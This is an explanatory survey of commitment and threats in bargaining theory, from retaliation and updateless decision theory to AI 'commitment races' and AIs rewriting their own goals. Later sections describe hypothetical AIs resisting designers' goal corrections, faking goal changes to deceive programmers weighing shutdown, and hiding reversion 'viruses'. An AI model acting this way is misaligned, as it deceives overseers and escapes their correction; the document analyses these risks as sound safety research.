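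Kavka and Lewis considered whether implanting a desire to retaliate would make retaliation rational, and concluded that it would not. Lewis argued that such a desire would conflict with everything else N cared about, so acting on it would not serve N's desires as a whole. MacIntosh replies that N should revise its whole preference ranking, so that after an attack it wants retaliation more than it wants to prevent harm. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, adds that N must want retaliation for its own sake, because if N wanted it only as a means of deterrence, N would stop wanting it once deterrence had failed.

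The new preference should also have limits. A simple desire for revenge would lead N to retaliate even if it learned that no threat could have prevented the rival's attack. MacIntosh therefore recommends that N come to want retaliation only against attackers that its readiness to retaliate could have deterred.

You can sometimes satisfy a preference by getting rid of it, odd as that may seem. MacIntosh imagines someone who will give you a thing you badly want only if you come to want not to have it. If you only wanted to own it, changing your preference achieves your aim, much as people who make wills try to bring about something they won't be around to enjoy. But the change defeats the purpose if you also wanted to enjoy owning it.

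A more serious doubt is whether a rational agent can make such a change. A person might need years of conditioning, although an AI might be able to edit its own goals. MacIntosh also assumes that rationality requires only pursuing one's ends efficiently, whatever they are. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, raises the possibility that it requires more, so that no truly rational agent could have senseless, destructive revenge as an end.

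In MacIntosh's answer, the agent changes its underlying values, whereas the house buyer's bet leaves the buyer's values unchanged. MacIntosh says N would have no reason to regret becoming a retaliator, because it would judge that decision by its new values. But retaliation would still be just as disastrous by its old values.

### Choosing the policy instead of the act

The computer scientist Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on the internet forum LessWrong in 2009. It is based on the view that an agent should choose a policy, which specifies what to do after each possible observation, rather than choose one act at a time. Most theories of rational choice have an agent revise its beliefs when it learns something and then do whatever now looks best. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything. It uses its observations to determine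 which part of the policy applies, but not to reconsider the policy.

Before the crisis, N expected −5 from a policy of retaliating and −30 from holding back, so an updateless N retaliates if the rival attacks. This choice depends on how the rival responds to N's policy. If the chance of an attack were one half under either policy, retaliating would average −50 and holding back −30, so N would hold back. If the chance is one half when N's policy is to hold back, as in the original case, a policy of retaliating is better only if it reduces that chance below 30 percent.

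Defenders of the theory say that such an agent needs no separate act of commitment, so N doesn't have to build a launch system, take a drug or form a special intention before the crisis. It can work out the best policy after the attack and reach the same answer, because it still evaluates policies as it would have before the crisis. This matters most when an agent has had no chance to commit itself. In a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, a being that reliably predicts people's choices tosses a coin and then explains the rules. If the coin lands heads, it pays $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have handed over $100 after tails. If the coin lands tails, it asks for the $100. A person who first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails can no longer make a useful commitment, and under most theories they should keep their money. An updateless agent pays, because its policy is worth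 $4,950 on average.

On this account, N can make the threat and later carry it out without any change in its options, values or way of reasoning. It retaliates because of the value of its policy across all the possibilities, including those in which the rival never attacks. Someone who saw only the retaliation might wrongly think that N preferred revenge to saving lives.

The usual objection to retaliating is that N knows the attack has happened, so it accepts −100 instead of −60 for a peace it can no longer have. Gauthier gave up the 1984 view for much the same reason. An agent that sticks to its earlier judgment after a threat has failed ignores the fact that making this threat did it no good. A defender of updateless choice can answer that N knew from the start that the policy might fail, and that agents who reconsider when it does are attacked more. Lewis's distinction applies to this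 answer too, since the answer may show only that N was right to become an agent that retaliates, not that N is right to retaliate.

It is also unclear which beliefs the agent should go back to. If N goes back to a time before it knew it had a hostile rival, it may have to weigh possibilities that it now knows to be irrelevant, and a different starting point could favour a different policy. Even if N can settle this, the calculation for N treats the rival as only responding to N's policy, when the rival may be choosing a policy too.

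## What happens when both sides can commit?

Schelling imagines a society where saying "cross my heart" makes any offer final, so the first bargainer to say it gets the price they named. He then supposes that people there have to bargain by letter. An offer binds its sender when they sign it, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. The house buyer might sign a final offer of $16,000 on the same day the seller signs one of $19,000. Neither can back down, so they lose a sale worth a combined $6,000 to them. Before signing, each has to consider that the other may already have signed, or may sign before receiving their letter.

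As with threats, being unreachable helps if the other side knows about it. The buyer's letter can't deter a seller who is travelling and gets no mail, so the buyer has to be the one who holds back. Schelling adds that it can also help to be visibly ignorant of how the other side makes its commitments, because the other side then knows that only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate. If both sides could stake their reputations in public but fear a clash, they may agree to keep the talks secret.

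### Chicken with unreliable locks

The game of Chicken shows how often such clashes might happen. Suppose both drivers try to lock their steering wheels at the same time, and each attempt works with probability *q*. A driver whose lock fails can see whether the other's worked, and Swerves if it did. If both locks work, the drivers collide. If neither works, suppose that both Swerve and each gets 3, as two uncommitted negotiators might split the difference.

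Let *r* be the chance that player 2's wheel is locked. With a locked wheel, player 1 gets −9 if player 2's wheel is also locked and 5 if it isn't, for an average of 5 − 14*r*. With a free wheel, player 1 gets 1 if player 2's wheel is locked and 3 if it isn't, for an average of 3 − 2*r*. Player 1 therefore does better on average with a locked wheel only if *r* is below 1/6.

Even a driver who always tries succeeds only with probability *q*, so *r* can't be higher than *q*. If *q* is below 1/6, each driver does best to try, whatever it expects the other to do. If *q* is above 1/6, in one equilibrium one driver always tries and the other never does, so they never collide. But the drivers have no way to know which of them should try. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both use the same strategy, each tries with probability 1/(6*q*). This keeps *r* at exactly 1/6, so they collide on average once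 in 36 games.

| Chance that a lock works | How often each driver tries | Collisions | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Always | 1 in 400 | 2.97 |
| 10% | Always | 1 in 100 | 2.88 |
| 50% | 1 time in 3 | 1 in 36 | 2.67 |
| 100% | 1 time in 6 | 1 in 36 | 2.67 |

Raising the locks' reliability above 1/6 doesn't cause more collisions, because the drivers use them less. It doesn't help the drivers either. They get 2.67, the same as in the mixed equilibrium of the ordinary game, and less than the 3 they would get if they both drove without locks and Swerved.

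### Why rational bargainers fail to agree

In Muthoo's model, both sides can commit and still always reach a deal. Each knows how much the other would lose by backing down, so they choose compatible demands. In an earlier model by Crawford (1982), a deal is not certain. If their demands conflict, each side can stick to its demand or accept the other's offer, as in Dutta's version of Muthoo's model. But each side knows only its own loss from backing down, and learns it only after making its demand.

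Crawford showed that when both sides can commit, two rational bargainers may both stick to their commitments and fail to agree. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford also found that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when high costs of backing down are unlikely. The Chicken example suggests why weak commitments are not safer. When locks seldom work, each driver can try to lock without much fear that the other's attempt will succeed, so both always try. When locks are more reliable, there is at least one equilibrium in which only one driver tries.

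Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) found that the risk can be much larger. In their model, each bargainer can either try to commit to a demand or wait. An attempt costs a small amount and succeeds with probability *q*. A bargainer whose attempt fails can still accept what the other's demand leaves. If neither is committed, they negotiate and split the surplus evenly.

Suppose the buyer and seller of the house each plan to commit to half of the $6,000. The seller would do better to wait, because she would get half anyway and save the cost of committing. If the buyer expects her to wait, he should try to commit to the whole $6,000. If she expects that, she tries for the whole amount too. She gets nothing either way if his attempt succeeds, but if it fails, trying gives her a chance of getting $6,000 instead of the $3,000 she would get by waiting.

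Both attempts succeed with probability *q*², in which case there is no sale. If each attempt works half the time, the buyer and seller lose a quarter of their sales and average $2,250 each, before the small cost of trying. If each works 90 percent of the time, they lose 81 percent of their sales and average $570. Drivers in Chicken hold back because an unbound driver saves 10 units by swerving, but a bargainer saves nothing by giving way to an opponent who has claimed everything, so neither side has reason to hold back to avoid a breakdown.

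If commitments never fail, three outcomes are possible. In two of them, one side takes the whole surplus and the other doesn't commit. In the third, both sides usually commit, so they usually fail to agree. If an attempt to commit cost 1 percent of the surplus, each side in the house sale would commit 98 percent of the time, and about 96 percent of sales would fall through.

*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* points out that the 2008 result depends on bargainers being able to commit only before they negotiate. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) later studied commitments that last for a random length of time, after which a bargainer can make a new one. The two sides still begin with incompatible demands, but they agree once one side's commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster. A bargainer whose commitment has lapsed can commit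 again and wait for the other's to lapse, and this alternative to accepting a poor offer is more attractive when the wait is short. In Dutta's 2024 model, too, the demands are either compatible at once or remain incompatible until someone makes a costly concession.

### Imitating the stubborn

Abreu and Gul (2000) explained delay without giving ordinary bargainers any way to bind themselves. They assumed that a few people are stubborn and always demand the same share, never accepting less. The other side can't tell an ordinary bargainer who makes the same demand from a stubborn one, so it may give in. This makes stubbornness worth imitating. When both sides imitate it, each waits for the other to concede.

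Suppose each side demands 60 percent of a pie, a day's delay reduces the value of any deal by about 10 percent, and each side thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the other is stubborn. An ordinary bargainer can concede at once and take 40 percent. Waiting a day reduces the value of that share by a tenth, or about 4 points, but if the other side concedes, the bargainer gains an extra 20. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the other side concedes at a rate of at least about 4/20, or 20 percent, per day.

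In equilibrium, ordinary bargainers on both sides choose when to concede so that each side faces this rate. The longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely they are to be stubborn, and after about 15 days all the ordinary ones have conceded. Since an ordinary bargainer never does better by waiting than by conceding on the first day, each expects only 40 percent, and the delay wastes about a fifth of the pie. Making stubborn people rarer doesn't reduce this waste if the demands stay the same. With one stubborn person in a thousand, the last ordinary bargainers would hold out for about 35 days.

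A more modest demand can shorten the contest. Suppose the buyer asks for 50 percent, the seller still asks for 60, and each side again has a 5 percent chance of being stubborn. The seller can now get 50 by conceding. She loses 5 points for each day she waits and could gain only 10, so she will wait only if the buyer concedes at a rate of 50 percent per day. The buyer will wait if the seller concedes at a rate of only 40 percent per day. Because ordinary buyers concede faster, a buyer who holds out soon looks stubborn, so the seller has little reason to resist. In equilibrium, she gives in immediately with a probability of 45 percent. If only one person in a thousand were stubborn, this would rise to 75 percent.

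Abreu and Gul found that if there are enough kinds of stubborn bargainer to imitate, delay disappears as all these kinds become very rare, and the more patient side gets more. The survey chapter *Reputational Bargaining* notes that many later models of this type also give clear predictions for this case.

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested the theory in the laboratory by introducing stubborn players. Other participants imitated the stubborn players' demands, as the model predicts. Some participants opened with demands that gave the stubborn players what they wanted. But participants made aggressive demands more often than the model predicts, and held out longer before agreeing.

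A later experiment let participants leave the bargaining and take an outside option, which in theory makes imitating stubborn players less attractive. The option reduced imitation and sped up agreement only when participants had the same idea of what counted as stubborn. Participants also took it too often, so it did not make bargaining more efficient.

A shared standard may also explain why people who can both commit clash less than the theory suggests. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of students divide 12 euros in an ultimatum game. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both could first bind themselves, at the same time, to a minimum share. A self-interested proposer has no reason to do this, since they can offer whatever the responder has insisted on and keep the rest. The responder should therefore insist on 10. But both sides mostly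 committed to half, and responders claimed more than half less often than when only they could commit. By the late rounds, almost every pair reached a deal, while some pairs in the ordinary ultimatum game still failed to. However, many disputes lack an obvious fair answer like an even split of 12 euros.

### Why AI systems might race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that AI systems might bind themselves before they have thought carefully enough. The argument concerns agents that consider only the expected consequences of their options, regardless of how those options came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they make threats whenever they expect to gain by it and give in to credible threats whenever resisting would be worse for them. When two such agents meet, each can therefore gain by committing before it learns what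 the other has done.

"Before" needn't refer to clock time, because an AI that can study another's code, or just reason well about it, may work out what the other has committed to without receiving a message. In Schelling's terms, it has opened the other's letter. A coward gives in to commitments it knows about, so an AI may want to commit before it thinks too hard about its opponents. The AIs would be better off as a group if they learned more first, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little.

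Kokotajlo gives the example of two AIs that each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into a war.

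Suppose two AIs have 100 units of energy to divide, but the first can use no more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 50 units for the first AI and 100 for the second, so the first gets about 33 and the second about 67. If the first AI asks for its Nash share and the second asks for its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, each will see the other as a bully demanding about 17 units too many. They could fight even if neither is greedy and both standards are reasonable.

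Commitments to resist threats can be dangerous even when nobody disagrees about fairness. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines two people on an island who can't deceive each other. One becomes someone who always carries out threats, and uses a bomb to enslave the other. The enslaved person then becomes someone who always ignores threats, which should end the slavery because threats would no longer achieve anything. But the bomb's owner forgets this and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut, and both die.

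One objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make more drastic commitments by changing its own code, and could prove them more easily. It might also be harder to retaliate against and have less of a reputation to protect. And people do fight, especially where no government restrains them. Another objection is that an AI foolish enough to rush into a commitment would fall for so many similar arguments that it couldn't hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. Kokotajlo doesn't claim to be certain that races will be a serious problem, and mentions having once resolved to be updateless and later being glad to have been unable to really commit.

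### Could the commitments be revocable?

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) describes a case much like Schelling's letters. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of it. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

The AIs might avoid this by making their commitments revocable, so that each demands 60 percent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni explains why each may still prefer a commitment it can't revoke. If one AI can see that the other will back down, it has a reason to demand more.

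Suppose the two sides split equally if both commitments are revocable, the side with the revocable commitment yields if only one is firm, and they fight and both get nothing if both are firm.

| | AI 2's commitment is revocable | AI 2's commitment is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **AI 1's commitment is revocable** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **AI 1's commitment is firm** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Choosing between a firm and a revocable commitment is another game of Chicken, in which making the commitment firm takes the place of Daring. In the mixed equilibrium, each AI makes its commitment firm 20 percent of the time, and they fight in one case out of 25. That is far better than certain conflict, but the option to revoke only moves the contest to an earlier decision. DiGiovanni recommends safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. These are meant to make fights less damaging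 without settling who should get what.

### Refusing to reward the first to commit

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Suppose two agents are dividing $10. The first considers $5 each fair, and the second demands $6. Yudkowsky would have the first agent accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The second agent then averages slightly less than $5, so it would have done better to ask for $5. If it demanded $9, the first agent would accept with a probability slightly below 5/9. Committing earlier doesn't help the greedy agent, because the response depends on how much it demands, not on when it committed.

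Against an opponent already locked into demanding $6, Yudkowsky's policy earns about $3.33, while always accepting would earn $4. The policy is worthwhile only if it discourages enough agents from making such demands.

Kokotajlo agreed that a truly rational agent would probably behave in some such way, but doubted that the AIs people build will all be like that. Developers might design an AI around standard game theory, which recommends the best response to whatever the opponent does. An AI might also pick up this way of thinking early in its development and commit itself before it learns better. Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem since 2009 without finding a way to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general rule. Yudkowsky accepted that a basic problem remained unsolved.

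Others objected that the policy works only if the opponent will adjust to it. Suppose each of two AIs sincerely believes that it deserves $6 of the $10. When one asks for $6, the other thinks a fair share for it would be $4, and accepts slightly less than two times in three. They lose more than a third of their deals although neither is trying to exploit the other. An AI could also punish others for disagreeing with its idea of fairness, in the hope that they will adopt it. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason for AIs not to reward greed, but it doesn't establish whose standard of fairness they should use.

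Kokotajlo later became somewhat more optimistic. Most people and animals resist bullying to some extent, and AIs might come to do so too. An agent that expects to meet many opponents who resist has less to gain from aggressive commitments, which would mostly get it into fights. AIs could also put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until they had found a good way to bargain.

### Committing without looking

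*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) that learn about each other's commitments by simulating each other don't need to rush to commit. On this account, an AI loses the chance to commit first only when it looks at the other side's commitment, so it can take as long as it likes to choose its own before looking. Intelligent agents would use this time to settle on moderate demands.

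The demands might still overlap slightly, so the post proposes a rule to limit the damage. Suppose two AIs each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other receives above 49 percent, plus another half point of the other's share for every point its own final share falls below 51. If they start with 50 percent each, these penalties leave each with 47, so they lose 6 percent of the pie instead of going to war.

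The second penalty is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an AI could demand 70 percent at no risk. It would get 70 from an opponent that asked for only 30, and 49 from an opponent that asked for 51, which is the most that opponent would have let it keep anyway. The rule offers much less protection when the demands overlap more. If DiGiovanni's two AIs applied it to their demands of 60 percent, each would end up with 20.

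Within days, an update to the post reported a "potentially fatal flaw". A careful AI could add an exception to its commitment and give way to any opponent that issued an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. This would avoid some fights without encouraging those opponents to issue ultimatums. But if careful AIs reason this way, an AI that commits without thinking gets what it demands, and the race returns. The updated post also cast doubt on whether an AI could avoid looking, since it might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to learn what it was threatening. After these changes, the rule for overlapping demands might still keep a small clash from becoming a disaster, but it no longer showed that races were easy to avoid.

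### Updateless agents can still collide

Updateless decision theory doesn't necessarily end the race, even though an updateless agent acts on the policy that looked best beforehand without having to bind itself first. Suppose each player in Chicken starts out believing that the other will probably give way to a firm opponent. The policy that looks best to each is to Dare whatever it later learns about the other, so both Dare. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, as Kokotajlo points out, and an agent might do it before it knows enough to choose them well.

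Yudkowsky argued that updateless agents shouldn't fear information, because they can always respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. Critics accept this but reply that the earlier self still has to decide which information should affect the agent's actions. Player 1 can avoid collisions by letting its action depend on player 2's, but then player 2 can gain by Daring. Ignoring player 2's action prevents this, but player 1 will then collide with anyone who is already committed.

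Player 1 can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. Which policy looks best depends on an agent's initial beliefs, and two capable agents could start with different beliefs. More intelligence might not solve the problem either, because it would help agents find ways to exploit each other as well as ways to cooperate.

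A proposal called open-minded updatelessness addresses the part of the problem that arises when an agent has failed to think of an important possibility. Suppose player 2 can perfectly predict player 1's policy and moves first. Player 1 expects player 2 to respond sensibly, so it adopts a policy of always Daring, which should make player 2 Swerve. But player 2 Dares, because it is a kind of opponent player 1 had never considered, one that Dares whatever it predicts. If player 1 keeps to its original policy, it gets −9.

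An open-minded player 1 asks what policy it would have chosen at the start if it had thought of such opponents. Let *p* be the probability it would then have assigned to meeting one. Always Daring would have been worth 5(1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 5 − 14*p*. Swerving whenever player 2 Dares would have been worth only 1, because even a sensible opponent would predict this and Dare. Player 1 therefore Swerves if *p* is above 2/7. If *p* is lower, it still Dares, even though it now knows this will cause a collision.

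This lets an agent commit early and still benefit from later thought, so it has less reason to fear thinking. But a sensible opponent can exploit this by Daring, which can make player 1 think of stubborn opponents and then Swerve. Kokotajlo objected that agents might race to behave outrageously in order to change which possibilities others take seriously. Defenders reply that player 1 is no worse off than if it had known about stubborn opponents from the start, since it would then have chosen the same policy. That may be a good reason for player 1 to accept the risk, but the opponent still has a reason to Dare.

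## Would an AI rewrite its own goals to bargain better?

MacIntosh advised a nation with a nuclear rival to make itself want revenge. Changing its own desires in this way might be easy for an AI that could edit its own code, but many writers on AI safety expect advanced AIs to protect their goals from change.

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would preserve their goals. Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips and considers switching its goal to making thumbtacks. It would judge the switch by its current goal, and because switching would lead to fewer paperclips, it would keep the goal it has.

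Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that this argument depends on how an agent evaluates the future. In their example, a chess-playing AI discovers a command that would replace its goal with one that every outcome fully satisfies. If it scores each future by the goals it would have by then, it uses the command and stops caring about chess. If it uses its present goals but assumes that it will go on playing as it does now, it is indifferent to the command and may damage itself by accident. It reliably rejects the command only if it uses its present goals and predicts that its changed self would lose games. They proved that this last kind of agent makes only changes that leave its behaviour optimal by its original goals. However, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Q-learning, a standard learning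 algorithm, fails to predict how self-modification would affect its later choices.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so on this view she never fails to pursue a goal she has. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and needs to keep the goal to get it. Southan answered that keeping a goal is usually useful, and that the paper claims only that abandoning one isn't irrational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a milder criticism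 by Gallow, who finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would have only a bias towards preserving them.

### A taste for revenge

An agent that judges every change by its present goals can still have reason to change those goals. Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions, such as an AI that deletes part of its goals to save memory. In the most important exception, which involves conflict, an AI might add a desire for revenge even to its own detriment and reveal this to an opponent, who may then decide not to attack. Omohundro (2009) credits the idea to Carl Shulman in *AGI-08 Talk*.

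In Chicken, player 1 could rewrite its goals to make Swerving 11 units worse. This has the same effect as the bond, so if player 2 can see the new goals, it Swerves and player 1 gets 5, as measured by its old goals. Player 1 judges the change by the goals it has before making it, as the standard argument says it should. The change helps player 1 because player 2 reacts to player 1's goals as well as its actions. The proof by Everitt and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that nothing outside the agent responds to changes inside it.

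Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would rewrite its goals only if it expected this to serve its old goals better. It will usually expect this only if it cares how other agents treat it and they can at least partly observe its goals.

In one illustration, the programmers of a paperclip-making AI are thinking of switching it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes. Suppose it would make 100 paperclips with its old goals, 50 with the new ones and none if switched off. It could also pretend to change, and would then make 100 paperclips if the programmers believed it and none if they caught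 it. If it thought it had a better than even chance of fooling them, it would pretend.

### Why not just act as if the goals had changed?

Miller and colleagues point out that their first condition can look contradictory. If acting on new goals would produce more paperclips, an AI that wants paperclips should already be acting that way, so it seems to have no need to change its goals.

An agent's best plan may include changing its own goals. Suppose a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it adopts a different goal. Acting as if it had the new goal wouldn't satisfy the villain.

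Most rivals, however, care about an AI's goals only because they want to know what it will do. In Chicken, player 2 Swerves if it is sure that player 1 will Dare no matter what. An AI that always does what is best at the time can't guarantee that it will Dare without changing its goals, but an updateless AI could. Against such rivals, an AI therefore needs new goals only if it has no other way to hold itself to a policy, or if they can check its goals more easily than its policy.

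Simply being able to rewrite its goals can put an AI under pressure to do so. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that visibly forces the person who casts it to tell the truth. If everyone could cast it before a business negotiation, people would distrust anyone who didn't. The ability also gives an AI less reason to keep promises for the sake of its reputation, since it could break one and then win back trust by rewriting itself.

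### How far competition could push

How much an AI would change its goals depends on how powerful its rivals are. Miller and colleagues expect an AI far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goals, because it has little reason to care how others treat it. An AI facing a few powerful agents would probably make some changes. A more intelligent AI would understand game theory better and might choose different changes. They present this as a challenge to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal.

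In the most extreme case, many AIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, and falling slightly behind is fatal. Suppose each AI splits the weight in its goals between what it originally wanted and being an attractive ally or a dangerous enemy. If the AIs that put more weight on influencing others get more resources, each has to keep up, until almost no weight is left on its original goals. An AI that originally wanted to make paperclips would die and make none if it kept half its weight on them. If it kept 1 percent, it might survive and make a few, so even by its original goals it should give up the other 99 percent.

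Miller and colleagues think such AIs might end up with nearly the same goals, but they don't predict it. The AIs could agree to limit how much they change their goals, although each would be tempted to cheat in ways that only one neighbour could see. There may also be no single best set of goals. In one of their examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that can't bear to get less than $80 will probably get it from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents get nothing. If ordinary agents split evenly with each other, insisting on $80 earns more on average only while fewer than 60 percent of opponents do the same. At 60 percent, both kinds of agent average $32. Everyone would get $50 if nobody insisted.

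### Would a narrower commitment do?

New goals can affect everything an AI does, even though a bargain may require it to commit to only one choice. DiGiovanni notes that an agent can get the benefit of one useful kind of goal change by adopting a policy for responding to threats, without broadly modifying its preferences.

A broad change to an AI's goals can also do harm that a narrower rule would avoid. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker leaves if it knows the castle is strong, destroys the castle if it knows it is weak, and raids the nearby fields if it is unsure. Suppose the AI loses 0 if the attacker leaves, 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows the AI can lie, the attacker ignores what it says and raids the fields, so the AI loses 2. Suppose instead that the AI has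 visibly rewritten its goals so that it never lies. It will then say when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. The AI now loses 5 on average.

A reader commenting on Häggström (2020), in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, suggested that the AI could use a random device to decide when to stay silent about a strong castle. Suppose the AI never lies but is bound to stay silent half the time when the castle is strong. Its silence then leaves a one-third chance that the castle is strong. If that is enough to make the attacker raid rather than destroy, the AI loses 1.5 on average, less than it loses as a known liar. The attacker must know the rule but must not see the device's result.

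An AI could also create a delegate by copying itself and giving the copy different goals. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports simulations in which an agent avoided creating successors whose goals would make them act against its own, but was indifferent to goal changes that would not affect their actions. An AI might still create a copy with conflicting goals if the copy would get it a better deal, just as it might rewrite its own goals for that reason. If the original AI keeps running, it still has its old goals and may be able to recall the copy. This option protects it against mistakes, but a rival that knows about the option has less reason to take the copy's threats seriously.

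### When circumstances change

An AI that has changed its goals once will judge the next change by its new goals. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To trust each other, both adopt goals that weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals.

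Suppose a war would leave the allies with 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave no paperclips and 30 thumbtacks. By their shared goals, war is worth 10 and giving in is worth 15, so both give in. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it approved of each change to its goals at the time.

Like MacIntosh's retaliating nation, an AI that has rewritten its goals may see nothing to regret. This makes the commitment harder to undo, because the AI doesn't want to be released from it, but the AI also won't try to correct a change that turned out badly by the standard of its old goals.

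The AI could protect itself by adding a condition to its new goals, so that it accepts further changes only if its original goals also favour them. In the example, the former paperclip maximiser would then have refused the third AI's demand. But allies may be less willing to trust an AI whose original goals still influence how it can change. A thumbtack maximiser needs to know that its partner won't stop valuing thumbtacks at the next revision.

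### Proving that the change is real

An AI can usually serve its original goals best by convincing others that it has changed them when it hasn't. Others will therefore want evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could show its code, or rewrite it so that its goals are easier to read. A group of AIs that want to keep other details private could submit their code to a program that reveals only their goals.

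These methods work best if the goals are written in an identifiable part of the code. One commenter in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* says that few people expect AIs to work like this, and that goals are more likely to emerge from a complex system like today's neural networks. Someone reading the code that runs such a network might learn little about what it will pursue.

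Even if the new goals are real, the AI may have left itself a way to restore the old ones. Miller and colleagues describe a hidden virus that does this after a set time. The AI wouldn't want to revert by then, so the virus would have to work against its will. The AI might not even know about the virus, because its earlier self could have given it false memories. It would therefore have to use resources to search for traps its earlier self might have set. This search and other agents' suspicion both make changing goals less worthwhile.

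DiGiovanni suggests that new goals might sometimes be easier to verify than a promise about bargaining. To check that an AI isn't demanding more than it would have demanded under another arrangement, others need to know what it would have done in a situation that never arose. If the AI hands all its decisions to a successor with new goals, they might need to verify only those goals. Whether this would be enough is an open question.

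### What behaviour reveals about values

Adding a desire for revenge changes an AI's effective objective. It also changes its underlying values if the AI now uses that desire to judge outcomes. One test is to offer to release the AI from its commitment, without penalty, after the commitment has failed and can do no more good. If player 2 has already Dared, a player 1 with a locked wheel would accept a key, but a player 1 that had come to prefer a collision to backing down would refuse it. The test isn't perfect, because an updateless player 1 might also refuse even though its values hadn't changed.

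Without such a test, values are hard to infer from behaviour. Everitt and colleagues note that any pattern of behaviour is optimal for some set of goals, such as the goal of following exactly that pattern. An observer who sees an AI take revenge can conclude that it was disposed to do so in that situation, but can't tell why.

Miller and colleagues argue that an AI's actions would constantly reveal parts of what it cares about, even if it tried to hide its goals. Making a commitment can be especially revealing. Suppose player 1 could have settled for 3 but locks its wheel, knowing there is a 10 percent chance that player 2 won't notice and will Dare. If a collision is worth *c* to player 1, locking is worthwhile only if 0.9 × 5 + 0.1*c* is more than 3, so *c* must be above −15. Locking the wheel therefore shows only that player 1 didn't think a collision was too terrible to risk, not that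 it prefers a collision to backing down.

### Should an AI need permission to change its values?

DiGiovanni imagines developers who, for safety, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This rule could prevent a useful commitment if the AI couldn't reach anyone. For example, if a war between AIs wiped out humanity, the surviving AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats away from what it values. DiGiovanni suggests allowing surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans, and thinks this exception would add very little risk.

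The case for the rule is still strong. An AI that makes mistakes when it modifies itself may pass them on to a version that makes further changes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) found that when an agent doesn't always choose the best action, its alignment with its original goals can deteriorate exponentially through self-modification. Inaccurate knowledge alone did not have this effect. Even an AI that chose perfectly could end up with goals its developers never wanted, like the former paperclip maximiser.

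Such a mistake could also be hard to correct. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that protects its goals will resist its designers' attempts to change them, even if the designers specified those goals wrongly. An AI that adopted a desire for revenge to deter one rival might defend that desire against its developers long after the rival was gone. Banning an AI from changing its own values would leave its developers with fewer unexpected goals to correct, though it wouldn't make the AI accept their corrections.

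The rule can even help an AI bargain. Like a time lock on a bank vault, it takes away the AI's ability to comply with certain threats. If the third AI in the paperclip example knew that the other two couldn't change their goals, it would gain nothing by threatening them into doing so. For this to work, the rule would also have to cover any successors they created. Omohundro warned that an AI with a built-in aversion to changing itself might build other agents to do what it could not.

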